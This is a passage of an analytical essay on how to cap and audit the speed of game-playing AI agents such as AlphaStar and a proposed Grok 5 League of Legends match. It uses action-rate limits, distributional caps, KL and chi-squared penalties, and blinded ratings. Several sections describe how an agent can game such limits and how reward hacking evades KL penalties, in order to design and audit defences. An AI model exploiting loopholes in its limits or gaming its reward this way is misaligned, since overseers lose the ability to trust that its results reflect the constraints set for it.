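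The main results concern how hard it is to decide whether the first player can guarantee the objective against any opponent.

| | One average | Several averages at once |
|---|---|---|
| Window length L given | Polynomial time, if L is at most polynomial in the size of the game | EXPTIME-complete |
| Does any L work? | In NP ∩ coNP, and at least as hard as an ordinary mean-payoff game | No primitive recursive algorithm |

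For one average and a given L, the algorithm works backwards from the end of a window. It calculates the best total the player can guarantee from each position within L steps, removes the positions from which the average can't reach the threshold in time, and repeats this until there are no more to remove. With several averages, the problem is among the hardest solvable in exponential time. If L is also unknown, the time needed grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

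An agent can keep to a cap on commands by doing nothing. The designer wants to know whether it can keep to the cap while also maintaining something its opponent attacks, such as its income. That involves at least two averages, so the case of several averages applies. An exact answer is possible for small games. For StarCraft II, the only practical way to find out what an agent can achieve under a set of window limits is to train one under them.

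## Constraining the whole distribution

A per-window limit stops an agent from exceeding a human peak, but the agent can still play at that peak far more often than a person could. If professionals reach 300 APM in one window out of twenty, an agent with a limit of 300 can do so in all twenty. A distributional constraint applies to the whole spread of action rates or delays, so it also limits how often the agent is fast.

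### Quantile caps

The simplest distributional constraint caps a quantile, the value below which a given share of the data falls. A designer might require that at least 95% of an agent's five-second windows stay at or below 300 APM. The agent can then exceed 300 APM in at most six of the 120 windows in a ten-minute match.

The quantile cap doesn't limit how fast the agent plays in those six windows. Even a 99% rule leaves one window uncapped, and one was probably enough to beat MaNa, so the designer has to set a maximum as well. The rule should also apply to each match separately, because a 99% rule applied across ten matches leaves 12 windows uncapped, and the agent could use them all in one match.

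For reaction delays, the cap should apply to the fastest reactions. A designer could require that no more than 1% of reactions take less than 200 milliseconds. An agent could then no longer make up for 99 very fast reactions with one that takes 20 seconds.

### Capping the mean of the fastest windows

A quantile cap treats a window at 310 APM like one at 1,300. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which banks use to describe their average loss on the worst days, takes the size of the excess into account. If X is the action rate in a window and α is the share of windows that count as the tail, then

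CVaR_α(X) = min over z of { z + E[max(X − z, 0)] / α }.

The best z is the rate that separates the fastest share α of windows from the rest. The second term adds those windows' average excess over z, so the result is their mean rate.

Suppose an agent plays 114 windows at 160 APM and six at 300. With α at 5%, z is 160 and the excess over z averages 6 × 140 / 120 = 7 APM across the match, so the CVaR is 160 + 7/0.05 = 300. If one of the six fast windows rises to 900 APM, the CVaR rises to 400. The 95% quantile stays at 160, so a cap on it would not detect the change.

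CVaR is still an average, but over only the six fastest windows. Under a CVaR cap of 300, the agent can play one window at 1,000 APM if the other five stay at 160. Setting α to 1 gives an ordinary average cap, and setting it to 1/120 caps the fastest window. A designer who worries about short bursts should therefore choose a tail no longer than one decisive fight.

### Matching human data

A stricter rule compares the agent's rate with the human rate at every quantile. The agent's rate should be no higher at any quantile if the aim is a fair contest, and it also shouldn't be much lower if the aim is human-like behaviour.

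DeepMind's *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* gives some of the figures for such a comparison, from AlphaStar's games on the European ladder. Each cell shows AlphaStar's APM, then human players' APM.

| Race | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 / 260 | 554 / 789 | 755 / 890 |
| Protoss | 205 / 234 | 537 / 907 | 621 / 1,814 |
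| Zerg | 259 / 317 | 823 / 1,663 | 1,192 / 4,199 |

AlphaStar was slower than people on every measure, which is much better evidence than a lower mean alone. But the human figures include needless key tapping, so AlphaStar may still have given accurate orders faster at its peak than people did at theirs.

A designer who wants a close match on both sides also has to choose a measure of distance. The popular Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the two distributions' shares of windows below any given rate, is poor at detecting differences in the tail. If an agent moves 14 of its 120 windows from an ordinary rate to 1,344 APM, the gap is at most 14/120, or 0.117, and the test at the usual 5% level rejects only gaps above about 0.124. The Wasserstein distance, which averages the differences between matching quantiles, is more sensitive to extreme rates. If those 14 windows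 were at 200 APM before, the Wasserstein distance is 133 APM.

### Shuffling the windows of a match

Even matching a professional's distribution of action rates exactly leaves a serious gap. Suppose the professional fights at 300 APM in 12 windows of a ten-minute game, taps keys at 600 APM in another 12 while little is happening, and plays the other 96 at 200 APM. An agent can use the same rates in a different order, for example by fighting at 600 APM.

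| Part of the match | Windows | Professional | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battles | 12 | 300 APM | 600 APM |
| Key tapping at the base | 12 | 600 APM | 300 APM |
| Everything else | 96 | 200 APM | 200 APM |
| Whole match | 120 | mean 250 APM | mean 250 APM |

The two players have identical histograms, so their means, quantiles and CVaR are equal, and the distance between their distributions is zero by any measure. Reordering the windows never changes this, because a histogram records how many windows had each rate but not when they occurred. No limit on the histogram can therefore prevent the agent from fighting twice as fast as the professional.

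An agent trained to win will tend to order its action rates in the way that hurts its opponent most. In a simple model where every action within a window is worth the same, the rearrangement inequality shows that expected reward is largest when the highest rate falls in the most valuable window, the second highest in the next most valuable, and so on. Korzekwa found that professionals reach their highest rates mostly outside combat, so an agent matched to human data has plenty of fast windows to move into combat.

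DeepMind's ladder figures don't show whether AlphaStar was fastest in battle or at its base. Korzekwa observed that its peak speed came outside combat.

### A separate distribution for each situation

The remedy is to compare conditional distributions, which describe how fast the agent and people act within one kind of situation. For every situation k and every rate x, the rule could require

Pr(agent's rate > x, given k) ≤ Pr(human's rate > x, given k).

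The agent in the example fails this test, because it exceeds 300 APM in every battle window and the professional does so in none.

The same gap can reappear within a situation. If "battle" includes skirmishes and decisive fights, the agent can be slow in the skirmishes and fast in the decisive ones. Narrower situations reduce this problem but need more data. A designer who wants about ten human windows above the 99th percentile to estimate it needs about 1,000 windows of that situation. If each match has 12 battle windows, 84 matches are enough. A situation that arises in one window out of 1,000 needs more than 8,000 matches. The real number is probably several times that, because windows from the same player or fight tend to be alike.

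DeepMind had 971,000 recordings of players from the top 22% of the ladder, but it found only 16,000 wins by players rated above 6,200, roughly AlphaStar's level. A designer who wants to compare an agent with professionals will have even fewer recordings.

Some situations have no human data. Few people would attack from three sides with teleporting Stalkers, as AlphaStar did against MaNa, because they couldn't control the units well enough. An organiser can then use the human distribution for a broader category, such as all battles. Exempting the agent because no human has tried the manoeuvre would reward it for doing what people can't.

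A developer who defines the situations after seeing the agent's games could place the agent's bursts in a category where people are fast too. An agent may also learn to exploit the definitions in training. If a battle officially begins when the first unit takes damage, the agent gains by giving its fastest orders just before that. The organiser should write the definitions before the match and count several seconds before and after each battle as part of it.

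A model that predicts the winner from the state of the game could identify the decisive windows without written categories, because its prediction changes most during them. AlphaStar's training used such a model. An organiser would do better to use one trained by someone other than the developer.

The same problem arises in research on discrimination by algorithms. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues explain that a decision-maker can accept equal shares of two groups and still be unfair, for instance by deliberately picking the less qualified members of one. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues give an example in which people are either blue or green. If all four combinations of sex and colour are equally common, a rule that accepts only blue men and green women accepts half of each sex and half of each colour, but rejects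 every green man and every blue woman. Kearns and colleagues propose requiring fairness across a very large family of subgroups and having an auditor search for the worst-treated one, though the search can be computationally hard. An organiser could similarly let the agent's critics look for situations in which it is unusually fast, then check their findings on matches the critics haven't seen.

### Penalties for departing from human play

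The narrowest possible situation is a single state of the game. Nobody has enough recordings of every state, but a neural network that has learned to imitate recorded games can estimate π₀(a|s), the probability that a human takes action a in state s. During training, the designer can then subtract a penalty from the agent's reward according to how far its own probabilities π(a|s) differ from these. The usual penalty is the KL divergence,

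D(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a|s) ln( π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ),

which is zero when the two policies agree. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

AlphaStar trained with such a penalty for departing from its supervised policy, the version that had only learned to imitate people. DeepMind used it to help the agent explore and to keep its strategies varied. In tests on one map, an agent that started from the supervised policy but trained without the penalty reached a rating of 1,020, and adding the penalty raised this to 1,400.

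The penalty may also have made the agent fairer. AlphaStar's interface let it select units anywhere and target places outside the camera's view more precisely than people can. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the agent didn't seem to exploit these abilities, because its training drew on human play. This suggests that a penalty can discourage tricks that nobody thought to forbid, but the evidence is weak because it relies on the judgement of TLO, who co-wrote the paper.

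Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, applied the idea to an agent's search for its next move. In chess, a model that imitates players rated about 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves. A short search guided by this model raised the figure to 54.3%, but it fell to 52.4% when the search gave the model less weight. In chess and Go, the search with some settings won more than 90% of games against the imitation model and still predicted human moves better than that model did.

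They had similar success in Diplomacy, a strategy game for seven players, with an algorithm that maximises expected reward minus a penalty, λD(π‖π₀). At λ = 0.1, it predicted human moves about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than a search without a penalty and also predicted human moves better.

These results are good evidence that an agent can become stronger without becoming less human-like on average. But the main measure is how often the agent's first choice matches the human's move, and an agent could score high on it while departing from human play in every decisive position. The chess test also left out moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock, when humans are under the most time pressure.

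Jacob and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the divergence in the Diplomacy algorithm is at most the largest possible reward divided by λ. If rewards can't exceed 1 and λ is 0.1, the limit is 10 nats, which would let the agent always choose a move that people choose once in 22,000 times. The agent's accuracy shows that it usually stayed much closer to human play than this limit requires, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

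An imitation model combines the habits of many people, so it isn't quite a human player either. Jacob and colleagues observe that the weakest chess models can beat the players they imitate, apparently because averaging removes each player's mistakes. The strongest model is weaker than the players it imitates. An agent that stays close to such a model may not play like any individual person.

Studies that ask people to judge human-likeness can also miss part of the distribution. In a ranking test by Guo and colleagues, viewers compared pairs of clips and picked the more human-like one. They picked real human movement in 74% of its comparisons, the team's best agent in 71% and an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent in 14%. In a follow-up study with 22 viewers, *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026), the researchers recorded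 25 runs for each agent and task, ranked them by success and human-likeness, and drew clips from the top five. This treats all agents alike, but an agent that moved like a person in only a fifth of its runs could still do well.

### KL divergence is an average

KL divergence averages a logarithm over the agent's own actions, so actions the agent rarely takes have little influence, even if no human would take them. Suppose people take some action once in a million times and the agent takes it 1% of the time, but otherwise chooses actions in the same proportions as people. That action contributes 0.01 × ln(10,000) = 0.092 nats. The other actions, which are slightly less common than in human play, contribute −0.010, so the total is 0.082 nats.

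An agent that takes an action 70% of the time when people take it half the time has the same divergence. The chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a|s)² / π₀(a|s) − 1,

separates the two cases.

| Human frequency | Agent's frequency | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.082 nats | 0.16 |
| 0.0001% | 1% | 0.082 nats | 100 |

Chi-squared averages the ratio π/π₀ instead of its logarithm, so a ratio of 10,000 enters the average as 10,000. Wachi and colleagues' bound on superhuman bursts uses the same average, which they call C, so the chi-squared divergence is C − 1.

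The direction of the KL divergence matters too. The search that Jacob and colleagues used for chess and Go in effect penalises D(π₀‖π), which averages over human actions. The one-in-a-million action then raises this divergence by only about 0.010 nats, because people hardly ever take it.

A penalised agent stays close to human play when little is at stake but uses rare actions where they are most valuable, such as in the fight that decides the match. If the penalty D(π‖π₀) has weight β, the best policy in a state multiplies each action's human probability by exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's expected result, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. To raise an action's probability from one in a million to 1%, its Q must be about 9.2β higher than that of the alternatives. With β at 0.1 and rewards of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the action must improve the chance of winning by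 46 percentage points. With β at 0.01, an improvement of less than 5 points is enough.

The penalty also averages over time. Suppose people choose the shortest possible pause between commands 30% of the time, and the agent chooses it 20 times in a row. Each choice adds ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, to the penalty, so the burst adds 24. Over a match of 1,000 decisions, that is only 0.024 nats per decision, yet if a person's choices were independent, the same burst would occur about once in 29 billion attempts. The imitation model should therefore take recent commands into account. If it has learned that people slow down after ten quick clicks, the penalty for an eleventh will be much larger.

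### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a proxy reward can sometimes grow without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

This result assumes that actions have predictable effects and that only the final state determines the reward, as when a language model writes an answer. If the reference policy's proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target expected proxy reward and any positive limit on divergence from the reference policy, however small, some policy exceeds the target and stays below the limit. If true value is light-tailed, this policy achieves almost no more true value than the reference policy.

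To construct such a policy, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of rewards above t to c/t. These rewards are rare but add at least about c to the mean. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) ln( (c/t) / Pr(U > t) ),

where Pr(U > t) is the reference policy's probability of exceeding the threshold. With c = 10, the exact costs for a heavy tail and a light one are as follows.

| Threshold t | Agent's probability of exceeding it | Divergence if Pr(U > t) = 1/t³ | Divergence if Pr(U > t) = e⁻ᵗ |
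|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the agent diverges less from the reference policy as its extreme behaviour gets more extreme, because it needs that behaviour less often and the behaviour isn't rare enough in the reference policy to cancel this out. With the light tail, the divergence doesn't fall.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the expected true value grow without limit. They tested two reward models for language models on tens of thousands of sampled texts, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. But they doubt that errors are independent of value in practice. They also stress that training may not find the harmful policies, because other policies score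 highly too, and that a bounded reward prevents the problem.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, because its reward is bounded. It could apply to an agent trained on a running score with no effective maximum. But the one-in-a-million example doesn't require a heavy tail, so a small KL divergence doesn't rule out rare superhuman actions even when the agent is rewarded only for winning.

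*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of language models that learn from an automatic checker, explains that a KL penalty bounds how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. Exploits stay rare if they are rare in the reference policy and the agent's divergence from that policy is small. If the human model produces a superhuman burst in one match out of a million, and the divergence over whole matches is at most 1 nat, the agent can produce one in at most about 9.5% of its matches. At 0.082 nats, the limit is 1%.

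A stronger penalty, however, can preserve mistakes. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), also on language models, a strong KL penalty lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 because it held the model to the base model's mix of right and wrong answers. A game agent held to human play in the same way would keep human mistakes. That is welcome in a training partner, but it makes the agent's results a poor measure of how well it can decide.

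### Penalties on the states an agent reaches

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan recommend replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty and comparing occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. An occupancy measure μ records how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. Small changes in action can add up to a large change in this measure. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

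They assume that the proxy reward has a correlation r > 0 with the true reward under the base policy, and that the agent never reaches a state and action that the base policy never reaches. Let G be the agent's improvement over the base policy in true reward and G̃ its improvement in proxy reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

G ≥ (1/r) ( G̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²(μ‖μ₀)) ),

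where μ₀ is the base policy's occupancy measure. With r = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the proxy must improve by more than 0.6 standard deviations to guarantee any true improvement. With a divergence of 100, it must improve by more than 6. The researchers also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give such a guarantee in general.

In the diabetes simulation, the proxy reward reflected the cost of treatment and the true reward reflected health. The researchers report the true rewards in thousands, and higher is better.

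| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on action probabilities | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

Chi-squared wasn't always better than KL. In a simulated pandemic, the agent scored −10.24 with a KL penalty on the states it reached and −10.68 with a chi-squared one. Penalties on action probabilities hardly improved on the base policy's −12.26. Each figure is the median of five runs at the best penalty weight. Finding that weight requires the true reward, which a designer wouldn't normally have.

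An occupancy measure is a kind of histogram, so the shuffling problem returns if the states omit the agent's recent commands. If each state includes the number of commands in the last five seconds and whether a battle is under way, the measure records how often high rates and battles occur together. Comparing it with the same measure for human play then tests the conditional distribution.

With such a description, the theorem's assumption about unvisited states becomes very important. In human matches, every win is a win at human speed, so rewarding wins and rewarding wins at human speed give the same result there. They differ only when the agent does something that never occurs in human play, which the theorem assumes it won't do.

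*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports that agents trained with the earlier method sometimes did reach such states. The method estimates the occupancy penalty with a network that learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's, and the original version trained this network too little. Training the network for longer greatly reduced visits to those states. Liu and colleagues also proposed training the agent against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation r, which gave better worst-case results. They acknowledge there is no principled way to choose r, and the best values they found ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across five tasks.

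In two of those tasks, the network detected no unvisited states, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare events. It could also miss superhuman bursts, which are rare too. A sample of a million human decisions has a 37% chance of containing no example of a one-in-a-million action, so the network may have no human example to compare with the agent's action. Chi-squared is more sensitive to rare actions than KL, but this sensitivity also makes it harder to estimate.

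Every penalty of this kind depends on the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes that an agent can come close to the best true performance only if the reference policy or the proxy reward is good enough, and that a weaker penalty leaves more room to exploit errors in the proxy.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use a reference policy. For each surprising new experience, the method predicts how the agent would behave after learning from it and after ignoring it. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the agent's score, as measured by the agent's current estimate of reward. In seven test tasks, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward. It probably wouldn't stop superhuman bursts,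 though, because an agent that values winning would assign a higher score to a burst that wins.

A penalty applies only in training, so the organiser still needs a limiter to enforce the absolute maximum. The organiser can also use conditional distributions to check how often the agent plays near that maximum in each situation. The developer can use a penalty to train an agent that passes this check.

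## Testing a claim that a contest was fair

A developer that says its agent played within human limits has usually set the limits, run the agent and chosen which figures to publish. An outsider with the right records can still test the claim. The first step is to restate it so that the records could disprove it, by specifying the quantity, clock, period and human comparison group. For example, "AlphaStar clicked at human speed" is too vague to test. A testable version is "AlphaStar never gave a larger number of accurate orders in any five seconds of fighting than the fastest professionals did", which Korzekwa's analysis suggests was false for the matches against MaNa.

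### Collecting the records

An auditor needs the time, type and target of every command from both sides. StarCraft II saves most of this in its recordings, and DeepMind published the recordings of all AlphaStar's online games alongside the paper *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. But a recording doesn't show when the agent observed the game, so a slow response looks the same as a late observation. It also omits any command that the limiter blocked.

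The limiter's log is therefore worth requesting. If the limiter stopped commands mainly during fights, the agent would have issued commands faster in them without it. If it never stopped any, the agent may have learned in training to stay just below the cap, or the cap may have been too loose to matter. The auditor can tell which by counting how many windows come close to the cap.

The records should include every match played under the rule. If an agent plays at full speed in one match out of ten, a random sample of five matches will include no full-speed matches 59% of the time, and a developer who picks the sample can leave them out deliberately.

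### Counting useful commands

The auditor should count both sides' commands in the same way, once including redundant commands and once excluding them. The table shows how much difference this makes in AlphaStar's ladder games, with AlphaStar's mean rate first and human players' second.

| Race | APM | EPM | Effective share of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 / 260 | 183 / 174 | 92% / 67% |
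| Protoss | 205 / 234 | 187 / 165 | 91% / 71% |
| Zerg | 259 / 317 | 211 / 205 | 81% / 65% |

AlphaStar was slower than people by APM but 3% to 13% faster by effective actions per minute (EPM).

The agent's peaks were lower than people's in both APM and EPM, but the game's filter for redundant commands works poorly at the peaks. The highest human rate in Protoss games is 1,814 with or without the filter, and in Zerg games it falls only from 4,199 APM to 4,166 EPM, so the filter evidently lets through commands repeated by holding down a key. An auditor should also count orders aimed at a particular unit or point, ignoring quick repeats. An agent that exploits a cap on APM by wasting fewer commands will look faster relative to people in EPM than in APM, and faster still in aimed orders.

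### Comparing short and long periods

Next, the auditor finds M(s), the largest number of commands in any period of s seconds, for periods from half a second to the whole match. An agent that exploits an average cap has a lower rate than people over the whole match but a higher peak rate over a few seconds, so its M(s) curve crosses theirs.

M(s) looks different when an agent exploits a per-window limit. The table shows M(s) under a cap of 22 actions per five seconds, for an agent that spaces its actions evenly and for agents that bunch them as tightly as the rule allows. Each agent can act once per game step.

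| Period | Evenly spaced | Bunched, sliding window | Bunched, fixed windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 seconds | 9 | 22 | 44 |
| 5 seconds | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| 10 seconds | 44 | 44 | 66 |

If the five-second count is barely higher than the one-second count, the agent is using its whole allowance at once. If the five-second count exceeds 22, the limiter uses fixed windows or exempts some actions.

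Peaks also depend on how much play the auditor examines. A player who exceeds 450 APM in one battle window out of 200 has a 6% chance of exceeding it at least once in 12 windows and a 99% chance in 1,000. The agent's sample and the human sample should therefore be the same size.

Someone who can't see the action rates should then mark the battles, and the auditor should repeat the comparison within them. An agent is probably exploiting the limit if it speeds up much more than people do in similar battles, or slows down just before the battles it starts.

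### Measuring delays and aim

For reaction delays, the auditor should measure the time from an event that a player can't foresee, such as an enemy unit appearing from an unseen part of the map, to the first command that responds to it. A histogram of people's delays has a single hump with a long tail to the right and hardly anything below 100 milliseconds. The histogram for an agent with a fixed delay has a sharp left edge. If an agent exploits a limit on its mean delay, its histogram tends to have two humps, with the important events in the faster one.

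A very fast response may be a guess. People guess too, but people who guess sometimes fall for feints, so the auditor should check those as well. An agent that responds within 50 milliseconds to every real attack and never falls for a feint isn't guessing. The auditor also needs enough responses. If none of 300 is faster than the permitted minimum, the auditor can be 95% confident that the agent breaks the limit less than 1% of the time. With only 30 responses, the auditor can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 10%.

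AlphaStar's published figures show why a histogram is better than a single number. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* includes a diagram that gives the agent's chosen wait between observations as about 200 milliseconds, while the text gives an average of 370 milliseconds and mentions possible waits of several seconds. Both figures can be right, because nine waits of 200 milliseconds and one of two seconds average 380 milliseconds.

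The auditor measures aim by comparing each click with its target's position and plotting the error against the player's speed. Unlike people, an agent with an advantage in aim won't miss by more when it hurries. AlphaStar chose locations from a grid of 256 by 256 points, and DeepMind said this made it less accurate than people within the camera's view and more accurate outside it. In an average over all clicks, the lower accuracy within the view could hide the advantage outside it.

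AlphaStar also picked individual units from a list, so it couldn't miss them by a few pixels. The auditor can count how often a player corrects such an order by repeating it within a second on a different target nearby. A professional presumably makes some of these corrections in any hectic fight, while an agent that picks from a list should make very few.

### Changing the limit

An agent can differ from people in all these respects without winning because of them. To find out whether speed decides matches, the developer has to change only the limit and see how the agent's strength changes. If the agent becomes much weaker when the limit is lowered to a human level, it depended on its extra speed.

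The developer can run this test in two ways. Tightening the limit on a finished agent shows how much its existing strategy depends on speed. Training a new agent under the tighter limit shows how strong an agent can become without that speed. Even if the finished agent fails badly, the new one might do well by learning a different strategy.

Each test needs many games, so most of the games have to be against other programs. If an agent beats a professional 5–0 under a loose limit and 3–2 under a tight one, the difference could be chance. Even if the limit made no difference, two losses in ten games would both fall in the second series 22% of the time.

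DeepMind ran the second version for AlphaStar in an ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one part of a system at a time. The researchers used one map and one match-up, and shortened the training to 10 billion steps, roughly two days at the speed of the full system, which trained for 44 days. They also left out the "exploiter" agents that normally search for weaknesses in the main ones. They rated each agent over 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents, on an Elo scale where the game's built-in "elite" opponent scores 603. The second column assumes the percentages apply directly to the normal cap of 22.

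| Limit, relative to normal | Actions per five seconds | Elo rating | Difference from normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | −1,540 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 | −395 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 | −121 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | −4 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 | 0 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | −129 |
| No limit | No cap | 1,392 | −148 |

The paper says the upper half of the table shows that lower limits substantially reduce performance. That is true at a quarter of the normal limit and below. At half the normal limit, the loss of 4 points is smaller than the random error expected from 11,000 games.

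Higher limits also reduced strength, which surprised the researchers. The effect is moderate. By the paper's formula for its internal ratings, an agent rated 129 points higher wins 58% of games, or 63% by an approximation printed beside it.

An agent with a looser limit could have played just like the normal agent, so the best possible agent under a looser limit can't be weaker. The drop must therefore come from the training, or from chance differences between training runs. DeepMind tentatively suggests that the agent worked on its control of units instead of its strategy, which is plausible. But the paper gives only one rating for each limit, so it is hard to judge how much a second run would differ. The unlimited agent might also have caught up with 44 days of training.

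### What the ablation shows about the matches against MaNa

The ablation is only weak evidence about the December 2018 matches. The agents that beat MaNa were a preliminary version that saw the whole map at once. Their cap of 50 actions per five seconds was 2.3 times the later cap, which puts it near the ablation's 200% row, but an action in the earlier interface probably did less.

The ablation also tested agents only against other programs, and a fast, precise burst should help less against a program that can reply just as precisely than against a person. The agent with no limit may not have clicked as fast as the game allowed, because DeepMind penalised its agents for departing from human play, and the paper doesn't report that agent's actual speed. To learn whether the December agents beat MaNa because of their speed, DeepMind would have had to cap their orders in fights at a professional's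 rate and have them play both their uncapped copies and MaNa.

Each limit needs its own test. In another of the paper's ablations, agents that only imitated people won 96% of games against the elite opponent when they saw the whole map and 87% when they had to use the camera, so the camera roughly tripled the share of games they didn't win. The December agents' wider view therefore probably gave them an advantage, however much their clicking speed also contributed.

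### A professional player's approval

The same paper concedes that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in real-time matches between humans and computers. DeepMind relied partly on TLO's judgement. He said the ladder version was very different from the one in the January broadcast, and was better than humans in some respects and worse in others. He also noticed that, now that AlphaStar had a limited camera view, it sometimes missed something when he did several things at once.

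That last remark is the most useful because anyone can test it. A player could launch one attack, then two at the same time in different places, and compare how long the agent takes to respond. TLO's general approval is harder to check, and he belonged to the project team and knew what he was playing against. A professional with no stake in the project, who didn't know which limits were in force, would be a better witness. Even that player could judge only what he noticed, and nobody can count 40 commands in five seconds in the middle of a game.

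Players on the ladder accidentally tested whether AlphaStar resembled a human player. DeepMind stopped evaluating a half-trained version early because its anonymity was lost after 50 games, and later spread the final version over several accounts. The paper doesn't explain how the anonymity was lost. The agent's style of play may have given it away, or players may have noticed an account that played an unusual number of games.

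### Blinded ratings in the AVA study

Blinding removes some of these problems. *AVA* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of agent in small StarCraft II battles. One kind used vision-language models, general-purpose AI models that accept images and text, and the other had learned by reinforcement learning. Each judge watched five recordings of each kind in random order, without knowing which kind was playing, and gave marks from 1 to 5. These are the average marks for similarity to human play.

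| Judges | Reinforcement learning | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Three mid-level players | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| Two novices | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The experts saw a much larger difference than the novices, which suggests that such a test should use skilled judges.

The study is too small for more than a rough result. The researchers report seven judges but list eight, from a professional to a spectator, and the groups in their table also add up to eight. They give p < 0.01 from a test that assumes independent ratings, although every judge rated both kinds of agent. A simpler test counts how many judges preferred each kind. If they all preferred the same one, p is 0.008 with eight judges and 0.016 with seven, so the result would pass the 1% threshold only with eight.

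The study's bigger weakness is that it describes no recordings of human players. A mark of 4.7 shows that the judges found one kind of agent more human-like than the other, but they might have given real people the same mark or a much higher one. The judges may also have rewarded competence. In a battle of three soldiers against three, the commercial vision-language models won 75% to 81% of games, while the best reinforcement-learning agent won 27%.

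The ratings also had little to do with speed. The definition of human similarity mentions tactics such as hit-and-run attacks, but not timing. The agents were meant to decide twice a second, but one of the models, GPT-4o, took 2.3 seconds per decision, so the game presumably waited for them. A recording wouldn't show the wait, so the judges could have rated an agent as very human-like even if it was far too slow to play a person live. Ma and colleagues leave measures such as APM and the accuracy of individual actions to future work.

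A better study would mix recordings of the agent with recordings of similarly skilled people and ask judges to pick out the people. A judge who sees 100 pairs, each with one human and one agent, must get at least 59 right to do better than guessing at the usual 5% significance level. To test fairness, the organiser should ask professionals whether they could have done what they just saw, then compare their answers with the command log.

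### Grok 5 against T1

Much work is needed before anyone can apply these tests, as a challenge from Elon Musk on 25 November 2025 shows. He challenged the best human League of Legends team to play Grok 5, a model from his company xAI. *TLoL* (2025) quotes him as saying that the model's camera would see no more than a person with 20/20 vision, and that its "reaction latency and click rate" would be "no faster than human".

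T1 replied that it was ready, and a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's developer, offered to discuss the idea. According to PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports*, Grok's official account soon called the constraints "fair". The only number in them at that point was 20/20.

News outlets interpreted the wording of the speed limit differently. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) took it to mean average human capabilities, while International Business Times took it to mean a professional's. The first interpretation would heavily handicap the model against T1.

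The limit on the AI's reaction time matters a great deal in this game. NOWnews reports that the Go champion Lee Sedol warned Faker on Korean television that the match would be extremely dangerous for him without one. Faker answered that the two sides would set a limit, because a match against an AI that dodged every attack in 0.0 seconds would be meaningless.

Giving both sides the same average reaction time wouldn't make them equally fast. Suppose a projectile takes 500 milliseconds to arrive and a character needs 150 to step aside, so the player has to react within 350. A professional whose reactions average 340 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 60, dodges about 57% of such projectiles. An agent with a fixed delay of 340 milliseconds dodges all of them. If the player has to react within 330 milliseconds instead, the professional dodges about 43% and the agent dodges none. To match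 the professional, the agent needs the same variation as well as the same average, and it must not be able to choose which of its reactions are fast.

The other terms have similar gaps. League of Legends players normally move with the mouse and cast abilities with the keyboard, so a limit on the "click rate", taken literally, leaves abilities unrestricted. The eyesight condition restricts very little. At a distance of 60 centimetres, a person with 20/20 vision can see details about 0.17 millimetres across, which is finer than the pixels of an ordinary 24-inch monitor. But people see this sharply only in the centre of their gaze, a circle about two centimetres wide, or 0.2% of the screen. A camera that met this condition could record every health bar and the map in the corner equally sharply at the same time.

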